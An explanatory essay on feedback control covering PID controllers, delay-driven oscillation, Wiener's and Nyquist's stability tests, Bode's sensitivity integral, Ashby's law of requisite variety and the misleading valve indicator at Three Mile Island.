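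The total can also grow when it should not. Suppose the furnace can warm the house by at most 25 degrees, and the temperature outdoors falls from 0 °C to −10 °C for eight hours. The house drops to 15 °C with the furnace at full power. The error is 5 degrees, so the controller adds 25 degrees of heating to its total every hour, although the furnace cannot supply any of it. When the outdoor temperature returns to 0 °C, the total has reached 220 degrees. The furnace stays at full power for another six hours, holding the house at 25 °C, while the total runs down. Engineers call this *windup*, and one way to prevent it is to stop adding to the total while the furnace is at its limit.

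### The three-term controller

A ship shows the remaining error clearly because the wind can blow from one side for hours. According to Bennett (1984), in *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships*, Minorsky's 1922 analysis showed that a device that sets the rudder's angle from the ship's deviation leaves the ship off course in a steady wind, by an amount equal to the wind's turning force divided by the strength of the correction. Minorsky proposed letting the deviation control how *fast* the rudder turns. The rudder then keeps moving as long as the ship is off course, and stops at whatever angle balances the wind.

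In his 1923 sea trials on the battleship *New Mexico*, Minorsky used the rudder-angle method that his own paper had called "unpractical", instead of this remedy. The ship at first swung about 2 degrees to either side of its course, but it steered very well once he added a response to its angular acceleration. The navy still removed the equipment, because the crews strenuously opposed automatic steering. Minorsky later claimed that the trials had controlled the rudder's speed, but Bennett checked the circuit diagrams and found that the claim was wrong.

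Industrial engineers reached the same answer separately. Bennett, in *Development of the PID Controller*, estimates that American companies sold more than 75,000 automatic controllers between 1925 and 1935, most of them simple on-off devices. Engineers who wanted better accuracy made the correction proportional to the error, then added integral action to remove the error that remained. Foxboro's Stabilog combined the two in 1931. It did not sell well at first, and the company relaunched it in 1934 with a brochure explaining how it worked.

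The third term came from a rayon factory, where machines worked lumps of cellulose into fluff. The fluff insulated the thermometer, so its readings lagged behind the real temperature, and a controller with the first two terms oscillated. In 1935 Ralph Clarridge of the Taylor Instrument Companies restricted an air line inside the controller, which made it respond also to how fast the error was changing. If the error was already shrinking quickly, the controller eased off before the temperature reached the set point. With this *derivative* term, the command becomes

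command = K_P × error + K_I × running total of error + K_D × rate of change of error

where the three K's are separate gains. Engineers call this a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative.

Control practice developed partly independently of theory. Governors with integral action existed in Maxwell's day, and many of the people who analysed industrial controllers in the 1930s did not know Minorsky's paper. The inventors had watched skilled operators, who allow for an error that persists and ease off as they approach the target. Integral action also had a drawback. An early Leeds & Northrup controller used it alone, which would have left no steady error, but the motor had to run slowly to keep the loop stable. Good control needed a balance among the terms, and there was no established method for finding that balance when Taylor put a fully adjustable three-term controller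 on sale in 1939. J. G. Ziegler and N. B. Nichols published tuning rules for the controller in 1942. Engineers still use such rules for a first guess, though *Physical AI* warns that they do not replace tests on the hardware.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same analysis to *activation steering*, which changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it runs. The paper treats the model's successive layers as steps in time and shows that several common steering methods are proportional controllers. In its tests, proportional steering left an error that levelled off above zero. An integral term removed this error after a large overshoot, and a derivative term reduced the overshoot. However, the error signal was the average difference between two sets of example prompts, calculated in advance, so the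 correction suits the average prompt and the method does not measure how far a new prompt departs from it.

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a PID controller for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The controller adjusts its correction as the error changes. It includes an integral term because the model's original training may continually counteract the correction. The gains are kept low because noise in the error signal especially affects the derivative term.

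### What the sensor adds

Noise is a problem for the other terms too, because the controller responds to a thermometer error as if the house's temperature had changed. If the house has a loop gain of 9 and no integral action, and the thermometer reads 1 degree too high, the house settles at 17.1 °C instead of 18 °C. The loop passes on 90% of the thermometer's error, but only 10% of a change in the weather.

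In a simple loop of this kind with loop gain L, the result contains 1/(1 + L) of the disturbance and L/(1 + L) of the sensor's error. These shares add up to 1, so a designer who raises the gain to suppress more of the disturbance lets in more of the sensor's error. Integral action passes on all of a constant sensor error. If the sensor reads 1 °C high, the controller keeps adjusting until the reading is 20 °C, which leaves the house at 19 °C.

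Designers can avoid part of this trade-off because the shares can differ for slow and fast signals. The weather changes over hours, while electrical noise in a thermometer may change many times a second. A loop with high gain for slow changes and low gain for fast ones can correct for the weather and ignore most of the noise. Such a loop doesn't help with a thermometer that always reads 1 degree too high.

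### Ashby's limit

Even with a perfect sensor, a feedback system cannot respond to a disturbance until the disturbance has begun to affect what the system controls. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby illustrates this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a thermostat-controlled water bath and a person about to put a cold flask into it. The thermostat cannot respond to the person's approach because it gets no information about the flask until the water begins to cool. Likewise, when someone decides to live at a high altitude, their body makes more red blood cells only in response to the lack of oxygen there.

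Ashby concludes that an error-controlled regulator cannot be perfect, because it gets information about the disturbance only through the result it is supposed to hold constant. If it held the result perfectly constant, it would have no information to act on. Minorsky made a similar point about ships in 1922, writing that even a controller that responds to the first signs of a turn can act only after the turn has begun.

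The formal version of Ashby's argument seems to understate what feedback can do. Ashby measures regulation by "variety", the number of distinct outcomes, as in his law of requisite variety, and shows that a regulator driven only by the outcome cannot reduce that number. But this measure ignores the size of the errors. With a loop gain of 9, ten different disturbances of 1 to 10 degrees still produce ten different errors, but those errors range from only 0.1 to 1 degree.

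Ashby addresses this by noting that many outcomes lie on a scale. A land animal becomes thirsty long before it dies of thirst, so a small water shortage can prompt it to drink before the shortage becomes fatal. Small errors supply the information that prevents large ones, which Ashby calls the basic theory of the simple feedback regulator. Feedback is therefore of little use where the first error is already a disaster.

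Even integral action brings the error to zero only after an error has lasted long enough to build up the running total, and only if the disturbance then stays constant. If the outdoor temperature kept falling by 1 degree an hour, the house with integral action would stay 0.2 degrees too cold, because it takes an error of that size to raise the base heating by 1 degree an hour.

To act before an error occurs, a controller needs information from a source other than the error. In Ashby's example, a mouse runs for its hole when a cat approaches, before the claws strike. This is called compensation, and it depends on the mouse judging the threat correctly. Wiener's two refinements add this kind of information to a feedback loop.

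### Aiming ahead and testing the road

Wiener's duck shooter uses *anticipatory feedback* to aim where the duck will be when the shot arrives. Suppose a duck crosses at 20 metres per second and the shot takes a tenth of a second to reach it. If the shooter uses feedback to keep the gun on the duck, every shot will pass 2 metres behind. Better feedback would only make the miss more consistent, because it corrects the aim towards the duck's current position. The shooter has to aim 2 metres ahead, and if the estimate of the duck's speed is 10% too low, the shot misses by 20 centimetres. Keeping the gun steady on the predicted point won't correct this, but watching the duck for longer may improve the prediction.

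In machines, Wiener puts a predictor inside the loop to compensate for a motor that responds late. He expects this to improve performance at a given strength of feedback, but doubts that it would ordinarily allow much stronger feedback. He also admits that the stability of such loops needs "a more thorough discussion".

Wiener also describes a machine that uses *informative feedback*, as the driver does with small turns of the wheel on an icy road. A generator adds a weak, fast oscillation to the ordinary command, and a filter picks out the same oscillation in the output. The machine compares the two in size and timing to determine how the motor and its load are behaving, then adjusts a compensator to suit. This second path corrects the controller's model of the plant, in addition to the ordinary feedback on the result.

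The timing of the test oscillation can matter more than its size. Suppose that during the fast test, the inertia of Wiener's gun turret resists the motion ten times as strongly as the friction of its grease. If cold weather doubles the friction, a steady push turns the turret only half as fast. The test oscillation shrinks by just 1.5%, because inertia dominates a fast movement, so a machine that measured only size might miss the change. But the timing shifts by about 5.6 degrees of a 360-degree cycle, which is much easier to detect.

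The method works only if the response to the fast test is a good guide to the response to slow commands. Wiener expects this to hold often when only a few properties of the load can vary, as with the turret, where the main unknown is the grease. If a slow movement met resistance that the fast test did not detect, the machine would adjust itself to the wrong load. The method also fails if the load changes abruptly, as when a driver tests a gritted stretch of road and then meets bare ice around the next bend.

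The size of the test matters too, although Wiener states his condition only in terms of frequency. In a linear system a small test is as good as a large one, because doubling the input doubles the output. A tyre grips up to a point and then slides, so it is not linear over its whole range. Gentle turns of the wheel stay below that point, so they are safe but may not reveal how close it is.

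## Why feedback can cause oscillation

The formulas in the previous section give the error that remains after a loop has settled, but a loop with too much gain or delay never settles. An old shower has this problem because the water takes several seconds to travel from the tap to the person underneath. Someone who finds the water too hot turns the heat down, feels no change, turns it down again, and soon the water is too cold.

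Suppose the person adjusts the tap at regular steps. Let x(n) be the error at the tap at step n, in degrees too hot. The water reaching the person left the tap d steps earlier, so the error they feel is x(n−d). If they lower the temperature by g degrees for each degree of error they feel, then

x(n+1) = x(n) − g·x(n−d)

Here g is the gain and d is the delay. When g is zero, an error stays as it is, as in the drift model with *a* at 1. Any change in the error therefore comes from the feedback.

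### Gain and delay

The table shows four showers, each with a delay of one step. In each, the water is at the right temperature until step 0, when it becomes 10 degrees too hot.

| Step | g = 0.25 | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | −6 | −10 | −14 |
| 4 | 3.1 | −7.6 | −10 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 1.9 | −2.8 | 0 | 5.2 |
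| 6 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 10 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 10 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0 | −10.1 |
| 9 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −10 | −25.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −3.8 | −10 | −13.4 |

With a gain of 0.25, the error settles without changing sign. With 0.8, it overshoots, but its peaks shrink from 10 to 7.6, 5.5 and 3.8. With 1.2, the peaks grow from 10 to 14, 19.1 and 25.5.

In the column for a gain of 1, each correction is the right size for the error one step earlier. At step 2 the water at the tap is exactly right, but the person is still feeling water that left the tap at step 1. That water was 10 degrees too hot, so they turn the temperature down by another 10 degrees.

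The delay determines how long each swing takes. An error that swings steadily falls fastest as it passes through zero, a quarter of a cycle after its peak. To keep the swing going, the largest downward correction has to come at that moment, which means the person must be feeling the peak just then. What they feel is d steps old, and their correction takes effect over the following step, which adds half a step on average. A quarter of a cycle is therefore d + ½ steps and a full cycle is 4d + 2. The gain also has to be large enough to produce the biggest change that such a swing makes in one step. For a wave with a peak of 1, that change is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), with the angle in radians, so the stability limit is

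g = 2 sin(π/(4d + 2))

The swings die out below this gain and grow above it. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, gives the same limit in cosine form and credits it to earlier papers, including a 1976 note by S. A. Levin and R. M. May in a population biology journal. Delays also occur in animal populations, whose numbers can respond late to crowding.

| Delay d, in steps | Highest gain with no overshoot | Stability limit | Length of one swing at the limit, in steps |
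|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.28 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.15 | 42 |

Older measurements require gentler corrections. Once the delay is more than a few steps, doubling it roughly halves the limit on the gain. Gentler correction is also slower. At the highest gain that avoids overshoot, the error eventually halves at every step when the delay is one step, but shrinks by only an eleventh per step when the delay is ten.

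Even with no delay in the measurement, a gain above 2 makes the swings grow. At a gain of 2.5, an error of 10 becomes −15, then 22.5. This happens because the person makes one large adjustment per step and can't revise it until the next, so the step acts as a delay.

A correction in a slightly wrong direction also lowers the limit. Matsunaga's own result covers errors in two dimensions, such as the distance between a pointer on a screen and its target. If someone holds the mouse rotated by an angle θ, the pointer moves at an angle θ to the intended direction, and the limit becomes 2 cos((dπ + θ)/(2d + 1)). With one step of delay (d = 1), an angle of 30 degrees lowers the limit from 1 to 0.68. At 90 degrees the limit is zero, and the pointer spirals away from the target however small the corrections are.

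### Wiener's stability test

Most machines respond continuously, and they smooth out a command as well as delaying it. Wiener's test covers them by treating the command as a wave. If a stable linear plant receives a smooth wave, its output settles into a wave of the same frequency, usually of a different size and somewhat later. Engineers plot the size and delay as a point on a plane. The point's distance from the centre is the output's size divided by the input's, and its angle shows the delay as a fraction of a cycle. An output half a cycle late is upside down relative to the input, and its point lies directly left of the centre. As the frequency changes, the point traces a curve called the plant's *frequency response*.

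In the formula from the previous section, output = AX/(1 + λA), the denominator is zero when A equals −1/λ. Suppose the feedback multiplier λ is 2 and, at some frequency, A is −0.5. The motor halves the wave and turns it upside down. The multiplier restores its size by doubling it, and the subtractor turns it the right way up. The wave returns to the motor's input unchanged, so it can continue without an outside command. A half-cycle delay has made the feedback reinforce the motion it was supposed to oppose.

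Whether the feedback is stable therefore depends on whether the curve encloses the point −1/λ on the horizontal axis. If the point lies inside, Wiener writes, the system will go into "unrestrained and increasing oscillation". If it lies outside, the feedback is stable. If it lies on the curve, the system will usually oscillate, but the oscillations won't grow. Weak feedback puts the point far to the left, and strengthening the feedback moves it towards the centre, where it may enter the curve.

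This is essentially Nyquist's 1932 criterion. Bissell points out that an engineer can apply it to measured data without an equation for the plant. The distance between the curve and the critical point also shows how much the gain or the delay can increase before the loop becomes unstable. The alternative was to find the roots of the system's equation. In *Automatic Control Emerges*, Åström quotes Erik Persson's recollection that doing this with a mechanical calculator around 1950 "was itself an ordeal".

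### One lag, two lags, three lags

Wiener applies the test to plants made of *lags*. A lag is a gradual response, like that of a thermometer in hot water, whose reading rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The lag's time constant, k in his notation, is the time the response takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its final value.

A single lag delays a wave by at most a quarter of a cycle. Its curve is a circle to the right of the centre and never touches the left half of the axis, so the loop is stable however strong the feedback is. Two equal lags approach a delay of half a cycle only at very high frequencies, where they reduce the wave to almost nothing. Their curve is heart-shaped and also misses the left half of the axis, so this loop is also stable at any feedback strength.

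In the model, a loop with two lags is stable at any gain, but this means only that the swings eventually die out. With a loop gain of 100, each half-swing is still 73% as large as the one before, which would be intolerable in a lift or a crane. A real motor with two lags usually also has a sensor with a small lag of its own, and a loop with three lags can become unstable if the gain is too high.

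Three equal lags can invert the wave without reducing it to zero. This happens at the frequency where each lag delays the wave by a sixth of a cycle. Each lag also halves the wave at that frequency, so together they reduce it to an eighth, and the curve crosses the axis at −1/8. The critical point −1/λ reaches −1/8 when λ is 8. The feedback is stable when λ is below 8 and unstable when λ is above 8.

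The book gives a different number. Page 105 of the 1961 edition reads: "All feedback with coefficient exceeding 1/8 is impossible." This mistakes the point where the curve crosses the axis, 1/8, for the limit on λ, which is its reciprocal, 8. The error remained in this edition even though it was meant to correct the misprints of the first.

Algebra confirms the limit of 8. If s is measured in units of 1/k, the loop's natural motions are the roots of

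s³ + 3s² + 3s + 1 + λ = 0

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability* gives the general rule that a linear system is stable only if all such roots, which engineers call poles, have negative real parts and so lie in the left half of the complex plane. At λ = 8 the equation factors into (s + 3)(s² + 3) = 0. Its roots are −3 and ±i√3, and the imaginary pair produces an oscillation that neither grows nor fades. At λ = 1/8 the roots are −1.5 and −0.75 ± 0.43i, well inside the stable region. Maxwell's 1868 condition for a cubic requires the product of the two middle coefficients, 9, to exceed the product of the outer two, 1 + λ, which gives the same limit of λ < 8.

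A designer who believed the printed figure would lose most of the benefit of feedback, because with λ at 1/8 the loop leaves 8/9 of a steady disturbance uncorrected. With λ just under 8, it would leave only about 1/9 but would oscillate for a long time after every disturbance, so a somewhat lower value is more sensible.

The gain limit is lowest when the three lags are equal. If one is ten times faster than the other two, the limit rises from 8 to about 24, because the fast lag adds little delay at the frequencies where the slow ones have not yet weakened the wave. Replacing a slow sensor with a faster one can therefore allow a much higher gain, even with the same motor.

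Wiener's last example is a pure delay, which passes on a command unchanged but T seconds late. Its curve is a circle of radius 1 around the centre, so λ cannot exceed 1, whether the delay is one second or one hour. In the shower, a longer delay lowered the limit because corrections add up, and the longer the person waits to feel a change, the more they turn the tap in the meantime. In Wiener's example nothing accumulates. Each trip around the loop multiplies the signal by −λ, so a longer delay makes the swings slower but not larger. The limit is still severe, because with λ below 1 the loop always removes less than half of a steady disturbance.

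### Steering a ship with two loops

Wiener observes that, for a plant with three lags, two or three successive feedbacks can do what a single one cannot. The designer closes one loop around part of the plant, which makes that part respond faster, and then closes another around the whole plant. This requires measurements both inside the plant and at its end.

Wiener's example, taken from MacColl's textbook, is a ship that steers by gyrocompass. Suppose the ship's deviation from its course controls how fast the rudder turns. The rudder's angle builds up from its speed, the ship's rate of turn builds up from the rudder's angle, and the heading builds up from the rate of turn. Each stage delays a wave by a quarter of a cycle, so the correction reaches the heading three-quarters of a cycle late. Friction with the water shortens the delay in one stage, but the total is still more than half a cycle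 at every frequency, so any gain, however small, produces growing swings.

If the deviation sets the rudder's angle instead, one of the build-ups disappears. The delay is then always less than half a cycle, and Wiener finds that any amount of amplification is possible. But the steering engine's valves control the rudder's speed. An inner loop solves this by measuring the rudder's angle and opening the valves according to the difference between that angle and the one corresponding to the deviation. With the valves open wide enough, the rudder's angle follows the deviation as closely as desired. Wiener reports that automatic steering by gyrocompass usually worked this way. Elmer Sperry's ship autopilot, which Bissell places among patents filed between 1907 and 1914, already had an inner loop for the motor that worked the steering engine and an outer loop for the heading.

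A real inner loop takes time to move the rudder, which again limits how strongly the outer loop can correct the ship's course. In units where the ship's inertia, its friction and its response to the rudder are all 1, let c be the rudder angle ordered for each degree of deviation, and K the rate at which the inner loop closes the gap between the rudder's actual and ordered angles. The system is stable only if c is less than 1 + K. If K is 4, for example, the outer loop must order less than 5 degrees of rudder per degree of deviation. Without friction, no choice of c and K would stop the ship swinging.

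The unstable arrangement is a form of integral action, close to Minorsky's remedy for a steady wind. Integral action always adds a quarter of a cycle of delay. Minorsky could use it because he combined it with responses to the ship's turning, which make up for the delay. Nineteenth-century governor builders had met the same difficulty. According to Bissell, designs that left no lasting error in the engine's speed often had stability problems.

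Wiener applies the argument to the body. A moving hand combines the movements of many joints, and he reasons that the voluntary loop must have other loops to support it, because a single feedback generally cannot stabilise such a complex system. This goes further than his mathematics. He showed that a single feedback cannot compensate for three lags as closely as one might wish, but it can still stabilise them at any λ below 8. The body may need several loops, but the evidence for that would have to come from anatomy.

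### What heavy feedback costs

Even a stable feedback loop makes some disturbances worse. Wiener writes that heavy feedback steadies a system at low frequencies, "but generally at the expense of its stability for some high frequencies".

In a plant with two equal lags of one minute each and a loop gain of 8, feedback reduces very slow disturbances to a ninth of their uncontrolled size. The benefit shrinks as disturbances get faster, and reaches zero for one that repeats every 2.8 minutes. The loop amplifies faster disturbances, by as much as 73% for one that repeats about every 1.9 minutes. If this plant were an oven and the cook opened the door every two minutes, the temperature would vary more with the controller than without it. Raising the loop gain to 80 reduces very slow disturbances to 1.2% of their uncontrolled size, but amplifies the worst of the fast ones to 4.6 times theirs.

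Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories found that this exchange follows an exact rule. Let S be 1/(1 + λA), the share of a disturbance that remains at each frequency ω. Chen, in *Principles of feedback design*, states the theorem for a stable loop around a stable plant:

∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity

The logarithm of the sensitivity is negative where the loop reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas cancel. If a loop cuts disturbances tenfold over some band of frequencies, it must amplify them tenfold over another band of the same width, or by 26% over a band ten times as wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. According to *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019), the control engineer Gunter Stein described it as "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

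A real machine hardly responds at very high frequencies, so the loop barely reduces or amplifies disturbances there. This prevents a designer from spreading the amplification thinly enough to make it negligible. Most of it has to fit between the band where the feedback works well and the band where it has almost no effect. A skilled designer puts it at frequencies where the disturbances are small.

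The theorem applies only when the loop's response falls off at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency, as it does with two or more lags. With a single lag the integral is negative, and the loop reduces disturbances at every frequency. Wiener gets this wrong. His formula is correct that feedback helps wherever the size of 1 + λA is greater than 1, so the curve must stay outside a certain circle. But in the next sentence he writes "inside", and he concludes that even his simplest case fails the condition, when in fact a single lag satisfies it at every frequency.

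A plant that is unstable without control makes the trade-off worse. Frazzoli (2011), in *Bode Integral*, shows that the integral then equals π times the sum of the plant's unstable growth rates, so the loop must amplify disturbances more than it reduces them. Consider a machine whose tilt, without control, grows by a factor of 2.7 every second. If its controller is effective only up to half a cycle per second, the loop must amplify disturbances in that band by an average factor of 2.7 just to keep the machine upright. With a controller effective up to one cycle per second, the factor falls to 1.65. Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, the first Bode Lecture of the IEEE Control Systems Society, focused on these limits.

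Wiener had found a similar trade-off in his wartime work on predicting the paths of aeroplanes. The better his apparatus predicted a smooth curve, the more easily a small irregularity made it oscillate, and the longer the oscillation lasted. He thought the two kinds of error had something in common with position and momentum in Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The predictor received no feedback from the result of the shot, so this oscillation occurred in an open-loop device.

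### Do open-loop systems oscillate?

Some systems oscillate without a feedback controller. A house with its furnace on a timer warms up every evening and cools every night because the timer and the weather drive its temperature. Other systems oscillate at their natural frequency after a single push, like a pendulum or a ship that keeps rolling in calm water after a wave has passed.

Some plants also keep oscillating on a steady supply of energy. Wiener describes an organ pipe with a constant stream of air crossing its lip. At certain air speeds the steady flow is unstable, and the slightest irregularity starts a vibration that draws more energy from the stream until the energy gained matches the energy lost. He also describes a chamber into which gas leaks while a pilot light burns. The gas builds up, explodes, and builds up again, at intervals that depend on the rates of flow and on the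 mixture that will ignite. The pipe could be described as having internal feedback, but it has no set point and no controller to compare its vibration with one.

Feedback can stop a plant from oscillating. Sperry worked on active stabilisers for ships in the same years as on his autopilot. Suppose a ship rolls 10 degrees to one side and, without any control, 7.3 degrees on its next roll to that side. A stabiliser that pushes against the motion, in proportion to its speed, could make the damping ten times as strong, reducing the next roll to 0.3 degrees. If the same stabiliser acted half a cycle late, it would push the ship in the direction it was already rolling.

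The swings that Wiener warns of, in the rudder, the bad thermostat and the hand reaching for a cigarette, come from the feedback loop. An open-loop plant swings only if its own mechanics or an outside rhythm makes it swing, and many plants, such as the road measured in paces, simply drift. So it is wrong to treat oscillation as the usual result of having no feedback, as the common summary does. A stronger correction would make the swings Wiener describes worse. The remedy is to lower the gain, measure faster, or add another loop inside the first.

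Real swings of this kind rarely grow for ever, although the linear theory predicts that they will. Wiener suggested that an amplifier in the loop may lose gain as its input increases, so that the oscillation grows only until the gain falls to the level that just sustains it. He thought this might explain why some tremors have a steady size. Friction can also set the size of a swing. Bissell mentions it as a cause of hunting in early governors, whose moving parts could stick.

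A constant swing therefore doesn't show by itself whether the plant or the loop is causing it. The simplest way to find out is to disconnect the controller, unless the plant is unstable without it. If the swings die away, the loop was sustaining them, and if they continue, the cause is in the plant or outside it. Their period is another clue, since a loop like the shower's, close to its limit, takes a little over four times the delay to complete a swing.

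## What the loop measures and what it is told to maintain

A loop can settle quickly with almost no error and still give its owner the wrong result, because it only reduces the difference between its measurement and its set point. Better tuning does not correct this. A thermostat in a sunny hall may hold the hall at 20 °C while the north-facing bedrooms stay at 14 °C. If the family goes away for a fortnight and forgets to turn it down, it will keep heating the empty house to the same set point.

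### The valve at Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Without that water, the steam generators could no longer carry away enough of the reactor's heat, so its cooling water grew hotter and expanded. The rising pressure opened a relief valve on top of the pressuriser, a tank that helps control the pressure of the cooling water, and steam and water escaped. The reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the first pump stopped, and the pressure fell. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open.

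A light on the control panel showed that the power that had opened the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the light showed only the command to the valve, not its position, like an indicator wired to a signalman's lever instead of to the switch on the track. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

This mistake did not have to ruin the reactor. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and poured in about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute, roughly three times the average rate at which water escaped over the first 100 minutes. A few minutes later, an operator shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He was watching the water level rise in the pressuriser, and he had been trained not to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control.

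The level kept rising because the cooling water had begun to boil. Steam bubbles in the reactor pushed water into the pressuriser, which filled while the system as a whole emptied. In normal operation, a high level meant plenty of water. The operators kept reading it that way and even began to drain water from the system. Their feedback loop was working, but the level no longer measured how much water the system held. If they had left the emergency pumps alone, the accident would have been a minor one.

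Other instruments indicated that the valve was open. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200 °F (93 °C) in the valve's drain pipe was a sign that it was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285 °F. But the pipe had often been close to 200 °F before the accident because a valve was leaking slightly, and the shift supervisor expected a pipe that had just carried steam to cool slowly. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building. About a hundred alarms had already sounded in the first few minutes, and one operator later told the official inquiry that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel.

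They finally closed a backup valve at 6:22. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water, and parts of it may have reached 4,000 °F (2,200 °C).

The same control room also had two lights that correctly showed that valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed when they should have been open. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. For the eight minutes it took them to discover the problem, the correct measurement was no more useful than a missing one, though the delay had no significant effect on the outcome.

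Operators at this reactor had missed an open relief valve once before. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record, *Safety Injection Occurs at TMI-2*, an electrical failure opened the valve on 29 March 1978, and the operators did not realise it because they had no indication of the valve's position. The valve closed when the power came back after four minutes. A year later they still had no indication of its position, only a light that showed the command sent to it. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, a summary for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, counts this gap among the root causes of the accident and rejects the command to close as a substitute for an indication of position.

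Seventeen days after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) instructed other plants to write procedures that identified several signs of an open valve, such as its position, the temperature of its discharge pipe, and the temperature or pressure in the tank it emptied into. Independent measurements are useful because one fault seldom corrupts them all. But the operators at Three Mile Island already had the pipe temperature and explained it away. A position sensor would have corrected their belief about the valve, but it would not have changed how they interpreted the level in the pressuriser.

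### Too few responses

Ashby's example of a buyer testing two thermostatic water baths illustrates another reason a steady reading is hard to interpret. The better bath's temperature record shows no trace of the draughts and cold objects that disturbed it, because a good regulator stops disturbances from reaching what it protects. But a bath with a jammed thermometer would also produce a flat record, so the buyer ought to check the water with a second thermometer.

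Even with perfect measurements, a controller needs enough different responses. Ashby explains why with a game. An opponent chooses a disturbance, numbered 1 to 3. The player sees the choice and picks one of three responses. The table gives the outcome for each combination, and the player wants the outcome *a*.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | **a** | c |
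| 2 | **a** | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | **a** |

The player can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, disturbance 3 produces either *c* or *b*. No letter appears twice in a column, so each response can turn only one disturbance into *a*, and two responses cannot turn all three into *a*.

The same reasoning covers larger tables. If there are nine disturbances and three responses, a given outcome can result from at most three of the disturbances, so at least three different outcomes must occur. In general,

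number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Ashby usually writes this with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. He calls it the *law of requisite variety*, where variety is the number of distinct possibilities, and sums it up as "variety can destroy variety". The law sets a minimum number of outcomes, which a player may not be able to reach. In Ashby's example with nine disturbances and three responses, the minimum is three outcomes, but the best play leaves five.

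Ashby stresses that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a fact about arrangements of letters in a table, so no invention can overcome it. For the same reason, it cannot show which disturbances in a real system need different responses. In one of his exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can satisfy any of them with just two drinks, gin for Mrs B and sherry for either man.

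A broader version of the law allows for this. If one response can produce the same outcome for as many as *k* disturbances, the minimum falls by a factor of *k*. In an extreme case, a tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of bites and blows to the same slight effect without any response from the tortoise, whereas a fencer without armour has to see each thrust coming and parry it. A designer who cannot give a controller more responses may therefore do better to shield the plant so that disturbances affect it less.

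The fencer also has to tell the thrusts apart. Suppose the player in Ashby's game has all three responses but cannot distinguish disturbance 2 from disturbance 3. The player must give both the same response, and because no column repeats a letter, at least one outcome will not be *a*. The operators at Three Mile Island likewise had an effective response, the backup valve, but the panel light looked the same whether the relief valve was shut or stuck open.

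### Does a good regulator need a model?

A player who always wins Ashby's game must match each disturbance with the right response. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem about this matching under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". People often quote the title as if it were the theorem, but the theorem is weaker.

Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two different ways. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcomes less varied by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. If they lead to the same outcome, the regulator does not need both. The best regulator without needless complications therefore gives one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because the system's state determines what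 the regulator does.

This is a weak sense of "model". The winning rule in the game fits on a card, and a player could follow it without knowing why the outcomes occur. The butler's rule is to serve sherry to the men and gin to Mrs B. It does not distinguish Mr A from Mr C, and it leaves out that Mr C also drinks brandy. The theorem does not prove that a regulator must be able to predict the system or contain a picture of it. It also covers only the simplest of the best possible regulators, and few real regulators are the best possible or the simplest. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) objects that the theorem depends on premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings" and finds it of little immediate use for neural networks.

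*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a different result about regulators that keep their surroundings within acceptable limits. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as things change. For example, whenever a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 21 °C has its heating on, the room is in some part of that range, so an observer can treat "heating on" as a belief that the room is in that part. The paper claims only that the regulator *can* be interpreted as having an accurate model, and it notes that a simpler model may make more sense of what the regulator does. The model is part of the observer's description and need not exist inside the thermostat.

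*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) puts the 1970 theorem to a more ambitious use. A *world model* is an internal representation that an AI system uses to predict its surroundings. Alicea and colleagues suggest that good regulation could guide the design of such models, which would compress the world but keep enough variety to match what the world might do. They warn against too many states as well as too few, as when a regulator has 20 states and the system only 3. Ashby's law sets no upper limit, because an extra column in the table never leaves a player who knows the table worse off. The warning makes more sense for a system that is still learning what its states are for.

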